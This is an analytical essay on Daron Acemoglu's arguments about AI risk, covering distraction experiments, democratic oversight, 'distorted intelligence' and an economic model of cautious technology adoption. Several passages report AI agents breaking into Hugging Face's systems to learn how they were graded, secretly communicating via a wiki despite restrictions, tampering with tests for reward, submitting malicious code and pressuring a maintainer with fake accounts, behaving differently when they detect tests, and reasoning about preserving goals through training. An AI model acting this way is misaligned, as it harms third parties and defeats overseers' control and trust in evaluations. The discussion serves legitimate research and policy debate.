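Acemoglu's claim is more convincing about promises than about warnings. A company that tells investors it will soon automate most valuable work has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Warnings that the product might kill everyone may also make it sound powerful, but they invite regulation, and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which Acemoglu signed, hardly serves the industry's interests. A belief can also be true even if someone profits from it, and Acemoglu accepts that some of the excitement has a basis. In August 2026 he told Lichtenberg that anyone who still thought of AI as a "stochastic parrot", a system that merely strings together plausible words, had their "head in the sand". He also praised the models' progress in mathematical proofs.

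### Testing the distraction claim

Fear of superintelligence may also crowd out concern for more immediate harms. The best test of this so far is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, in samples balanced for gender and ideology. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

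In each experiment, some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

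The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on views of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The numbers in brackets are p-values, which Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

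| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

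If the headlines distracted people, the numbers should be negative. The only negative number is a drop of 0.42 points in how much participants in the second experiment thought immediate harms would matter, and it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate all the statements about immediate harms instead of one chosen at random. It was probably due to chance, though a small effect remains possible. Across all groups in the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

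This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which a frightened reader has no concern left for ordinary problems. It is weaker evidence against Acemoglu, because five headlines read on one occasion are far less exposure than years of news coverage. Anyone filling in a rating scale can also mark every danger as serious, while a government drafting a bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which dangers to address.

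In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the case about institutions in more detail than Acemoglu does. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, that researchers can study only so many dangers, and that priorities can conflict. A law that restricted the open release of models to stop a rogue AI might make it harder to keep AI transparent or to prevent monopolies, which would worsen the concentration of power that worries Acemoglu. They still want some research on extinction risks to continue and object only to treating it as a global priority.

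Budgets, bills and research grants could show whether this has actually happened, but the experiments did not cover them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle whether it affects agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

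The amount of attention an institution can give is not fixed, either. Alarm about superintelligence might persuade a government to hire AI experts who then also work on surveillance or jobs. Lichtenberg reported that anxiety about AI and a backlash against data centres had become major issues in the 2026 midterm campaign, so years of talk about superintelligence had not kept more immediate concerns out of politics. Those concerns may still have received less money and legislative time than they deserved.

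### Who should decide

Acemoglu's underlying objection is to letting a few people set the direction of AI. He raised it in October 2026, in the second of the questions that Gans collected. He says the public hears that AI will transform work, science, politics and daily life, but also that it should leave such an important technology to experts, and he finds these messages hard to reconcile in a democracy. He argues that if AI is half as important as its makers say, its direction is "for democratic institutions to decide".

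He then set out the case for the experts, which did not convince him: politics is too polarised, the subject is too complex for most citizens, competition between companies and between the United States and China restrains developers, and the industry's leaders are decent enough to trust. On polarisation, he replied that large challenges sometimes bring societies together. He had given Lichtenberg examples in August, including Ireland's debate on abortion, where grassroots campaigning and public participation changed many people's minds. His answer on competition is implicit in the Corporation X article, where rivalry may make companies more ruthless.

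Gans agrees with part of the diagnosis. In his reply to Acemoglu's first question, he writes that a person always chooses what an AI system is trained to pursue, and that the choices of people in AI laboratories therefore affect everyone else. He cites the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its models without any public convention. But Acemoglu favours strict advance limits on where people may use AI, for safety reasons, and Gans worries that these would put "experimentation in the hands of the few" and so could shift control of AI from one small group to another. He would rather let people try things and deal with problems as they appear.

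Alexander raised a similar worry in 2021 about Acemoglu's call for "oversight from society and government". He noted that the sixteenth-century Catholic Church would have been glad to oversee the printing press, and asked how government oversight could protect people from a surveillance state that the government runs. Acemoglu would presumably answer that he means democratic oversight, but this would help only in countries that have it.

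Some AI executives now use the same language. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 of "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replies that nobody voted for the race to AGI or would vote for it if asked. The disagreement is about whether voters may only set rules for products that companies have already chosen to build, or may also reject AGI itself as a goal.

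Acemoglu's proposals in *Nature* are milder than his rhetoric. Besides neutral taxes and a law on data markets, he wants a specialised AI agency, modelled partly on the US National Institutes of Health, to build expertise and fund neglected research. That would give experts considerable influence, although they would answer to elected governments. Voters might well share his priorities, since Hoes and Gilardi's participants already thought immediate harms were the more likely danger. If they do, talk of superintelligence has not distracted the people he most wants to hear from.

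## How Acemoglu and safety researchers differ on extinction risk

By September 2026 Acemoglu agreed with AI safety researchers on more than his earlier articles would suggest. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, he accepts that current models clearly act against human objectives, and he calls preventing a rogue superintelligence urgent. He reports that safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have conceded that the race to build stronger models is irresponsible, adding "finally!" He disagrees on a narrow point, saying he has seen no convincing sign that models would escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored".

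Much of the disagreement is about that "if". A safety researcher could agree that a well-trained, well-monitored model would stay under control and still expect a disaster, because nobody knows how to train and monitor a far more capable model well, or because companies in a race won't take the time. Acemoglu's sentence does not rule out either possibility.

Acemoglu also still complains that the debate about AI's existential threat hides more immediate risks. In the same month, Ramírez (2026) quoted him saying this in the headline of *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*, an interview for the Spanish site elDiario.es. He can hold both views if he thinks the danger from misbehaving models is real but most people have misunderstood its cause.

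### Distorted intelligence

In the best-known of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation to find out how they were being graded. In the Norwegian edition of his article, Agenda Magasin's *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), Acemoglu writes that people usually picture the AI as a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. He thinks it may instead be a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work.

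His explanation is that a company cannot directly measure whether a model does good work, so in reinforcement learning it rewards something it can count, such as time users spend with the product or benchmark scores. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever a program passes its tests. The agent can earn the reward by repairing the program or by tampering with the tests, and training will reinforce whichever method works. Acemoglu lists the results as cheating, obfuscation, overconfidence in wrong answers and flattery.

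Acemoglu has evidence for this part of his argument, and few safety researchers would dispute it. One of the agents in the Hugging Face incident noted that the break-in was outside its intended scope, then gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for carrying on. Anthropic attributed its own models' breaches to "recklessness" in the narrow pursuit of a task.

Acemoglu makes clear that the rest of the explanation is conjecture. Companies want models that are good at coding, legal work and advanced mathematics. They could build a separate model or application for each, but they repeatedly adjust the weights, the numbers that determine everything a model does, of one large language model. Acemoglu suggests that each round may cause a kind of overfitting, in which the model learns to score well on one measure in ways that don't carry over to other work. The new skill may then distort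 the model's overall performance. He says that nobody can know this for sure because the models are too complex and opaque. If his "suspicion is correct", he writes, the result is "a brittle house of cards" that malfunctions more as people demand more of it.

Some evidence supports the idea that narrow training can have wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began giving hostile and dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Acemoglu also suspects that narrow training makes models less competent, but the evidence is against him on this. Agents became far better at the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects while companies were training them in the way he criticises, so training can apparently worsen a model's behaviour and still improve its work.

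According to Social Europe's summary of the article, Acemoglu proposes simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work. Simplicity alone won't be enough, since the share of tasks completed is about as simple as a measure can be, and Acemoglu names it among those that models game. Confinement is more promising, because an agent that can only read and draft contracts has little opportunity to attack anyone's servers. But the restrictions have to hold against agents that look for ways around them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that OpenAI's agents also used an old wiki site to communicate with one another despite restrictions on doing so.

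### Super and distorted

Acemoglu asked on Twitter whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence. Gans wrote that an AI could be both superintelligent and distorted, and that this is the traditional worry of AI safety. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine is extremely good at achieving its goal, but the goal poorly describes what anyone wanted, so the machine turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people.

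Gans is right about this. Acemoglu's best defence is his demanding definition of intelligence, under which a badly distorted system would not count as superintelligent. But that definition only affects what we call the paperclip machine. A system could meet the Future of Life Institute's definition of superintelligence and still have terrible goals. Acemoglu needs to show that distortion will keep models too weak to be dangerous, so his case depends heavily on his "house of cards" argument.

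The two economists also disagree about the remedy. Gans describes Acemoglu's remedy as building walls around the use of AI instead of guardrails into its training, and compares it to the way laboratories handle dangerous pathogens. He accepts that this makes sense for anyone terrified of an epidemic, but argues that walls stifle experimentation and that most of today's uses of AI would not exist with them. He admits he is biased, because cautious people would probably have banned his own start-up. He prefers to deal with harms as they appear, as societies have learned to do with human distortions.

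That policy is sensible for reversible harms. For example, a firm can withdraw its chatbot if it finds the chatbot flattering customers into bad purchases. But nobody can learn from extinction after it happens, and Gans, who is optimistic about managing AI's faults, does not explain how to recognise an irreversible one in time.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

If distorted intelligence is the whole explanation, models should misbehave mainly when it helps them finish a task or raise a score. Better measures should then reduce misconduct everywhere, including in situations that models cannot recognise as tests. Many safety researchers expect something worse. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, these researchers think alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. In that case, better measures would reduce misconduct mostly where models detect signs of monitoring,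 and some models would protect particular goals even when doing so brought no reward.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has produced evidence that fits both views. During one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. It had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and given it internet access, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

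For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance can't explain the attacks. The model could produce the right moral judgment, but that judgment did not govern its actions during a task. Acemoglu could fairly call this distorted. A safety researcher would add that a more capable model with the same gap between judgment and action would be more dangerous.

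Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which is what Acemoglu would expect if better training works. They also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising a test, and researchers can't tell how much from the attack rate alone. To find out, they would need tests that models can't distinguish from real work, or a way to suppress a model's suspicion and see whether the attacks return.

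In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Distorted intelligence explains this less well, because the behavior is hard to describe as chasing a score. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

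Acemoglu's confidence depends on companies being able to correct models by training them better. Training is less reliable for this if a model chooses its behaviour in training to preserve its goals. Still, the model reasoned this way only occasionally and its goals appeared harmless, so the report is a warning about a mechanism, not proof that any model is trying to escape.

Distorted intelligence explains the break-ins of 2026 well, but it is a poor reason for confidence about later models. Kapoor and Narayanan, who look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, share Acemoglu's reluctance to treat AI as a rival being. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrasted their view with both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Someone who shares that reluctance can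 still worry, because a machine can do irreversible damage without being a rival being.

### When to adopt a technology that might be dangerous

Acemoglu had already studied whether to act early or wait for harm to appear. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a mathematical model of an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

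A two-period example shows why it can be better to wait before adopting a new technology. Suppose the old technology produces 100 in each period, while the new one produces 110 in the first and 130 in the second. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful, and everyone finds out at the end of the first period. If it is harmful, a sector that has already adopted it has a 50% chance of being stuck with it, which causes damage of 300.

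| What happens | Probability | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is safe | 80% | 110 + 130 = 240 | 100 + 130 = 230 |
| It is harmful, but the sector can switch back | 10% | 110 + 100 = 210 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| It is harmful and the sector is stuck | 10% | 110 + 130 − 300 = −60 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Expected total | | 207 | 224 |

Adopting early turns out better than waiting in nine cases out of ten, but worse on average. Waiting gives up 10 in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 27. If every sector could always switch back, there would be no expected loss and everyone should adopt at once, as Gans would like. With the numbers in the table, adopting at once is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below about 7%.

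Acemoglu and Lensman's full model makes the same comparison continuously. A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, gₒ and gₙ are their growth rates, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output available today. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is how quickly it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance of being stuck. These three terms multiply the value of everything the sector would lose from then on, where δ is the size of the damage and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

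Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start it at 20% and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Under their formula, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Adoption should therefore start slowly in the sectors with the least potential damage, then speed up, reaching the most dangerous sectors last. In their illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

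In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly when its possible damage is large, because the damage grows with the technology's power. Better language generation, for instance, also makes better disinformation. In the two-period example, if the new technology produced 150 in the second period and the damage grew in proportion, the advantage of waiting would rise from 17 to almost 20. When the possible damage is small, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

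Unregulated firms will adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so it would adopt early even though society would want it to wait. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this but require a lot of information. A cruder alternative is to let low-risk sectors choose freely and ban the technology in high-risk ones until it has proved fairly safe.

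The model gives a clear rationale for Acemoglu's caution, but it excludes Gans's main point by assuming that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many people use the technology. If people discover AI's faults mostly by using it, they learn less by waiting, and a regulator should allow limited trials. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and leave it for later work. They also say the numbers are hugely uncertain, so the "40 years" figure is only an illustration.

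The model is poorly suited to extinction risk because damage in it depends on how many sectors use the technology, whereas a superintelligence that escaped from one laboratory could threaten everyone before any sector had adopted it. A government that feared this would need to control the technology's development as well as its use.

### Signing the call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, Acemoglu signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, which calls for a prohibition on development until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by Hardin. He was also a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025. He therefore takes part in the safety field's work, but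 his advisory role does not commit him to anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

Acemoglu doesn't directly explain in his published articles on AI why he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence while doubting that even AGI is near, so any explanation is an interpretation. The simplest is that the ban serves as insurance. If superintelligence is unlikely soon, banning it would sacrifice little, and if he is wrong about the timing, the ban could prevent an irreversible disaster. His model with Lensman supports similar caution, and its ban on high-risk uses until they prove fairly safe resembles the statement's first condition.

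Another interpretation relies on his objection to AGI as a goal. He wants money and talent to move away from machines that replace people, whether or not superintelligence is possible, and a prohibition would push them that way. The demand for public support also matches his insistence that democratic institutions should choose AI's direction. This interpretation probably fits his other writing better, although he may have had both reasons.

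In 2024 Acemoglu complained that talk of superintelligence feeds the industry's hype. That complaint is in some tension with the petition, which generates a lot of such talk with Prince Harry among its signatories. Acemoglu might reply that a call for prohibition hardly helps the industry.

### Beside three safety researchers

Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the same statement, and their comments in Hardin's press release have much in common with Acemoglu's views. Bengio wants AI that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use", so he shares Acemoglu's fear of human misuse. But he thinks AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he also urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories. Russell says the proposed prohibition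 amounts to requiring adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves see "a significant chance" of human extinction.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts his personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026).

Acemoglu has offered no such figure. He and Lensman got the 20% in their model by doubling a survey's median of about 10% for existential risk to include lesser disasters, so it is not his estimate of extinction risk. Without a number, it is hard to say how far his view is from Hubinger's, since someone who put the risk at 1% could also call it urgent.

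| | Timing | Main danger | Probability of extinction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AGI is not close; gives no date | People misusing AI, and unreliable models | Gives none | Better measures, confined uses, democratic control; signed the call for prohibition |
| Bengio | AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years | Misalignment and malicious use | Gives none in these statements | AI designed to be incapable of harm, and a stronger public say; signed the call |
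| Russell | Gives none in this statement | Extinction from superintelligence without adequate safeguards | Gives no figure of his own; cites developers' "significant chance" | Adequate safety measures first; signed the call |
| Hubinger | Sees a serious risk within a decade; current models low-risk | Extinction caused by AI | Above 10% within a decade | Gives none with the estimate; leads alignment research at Anthropic |
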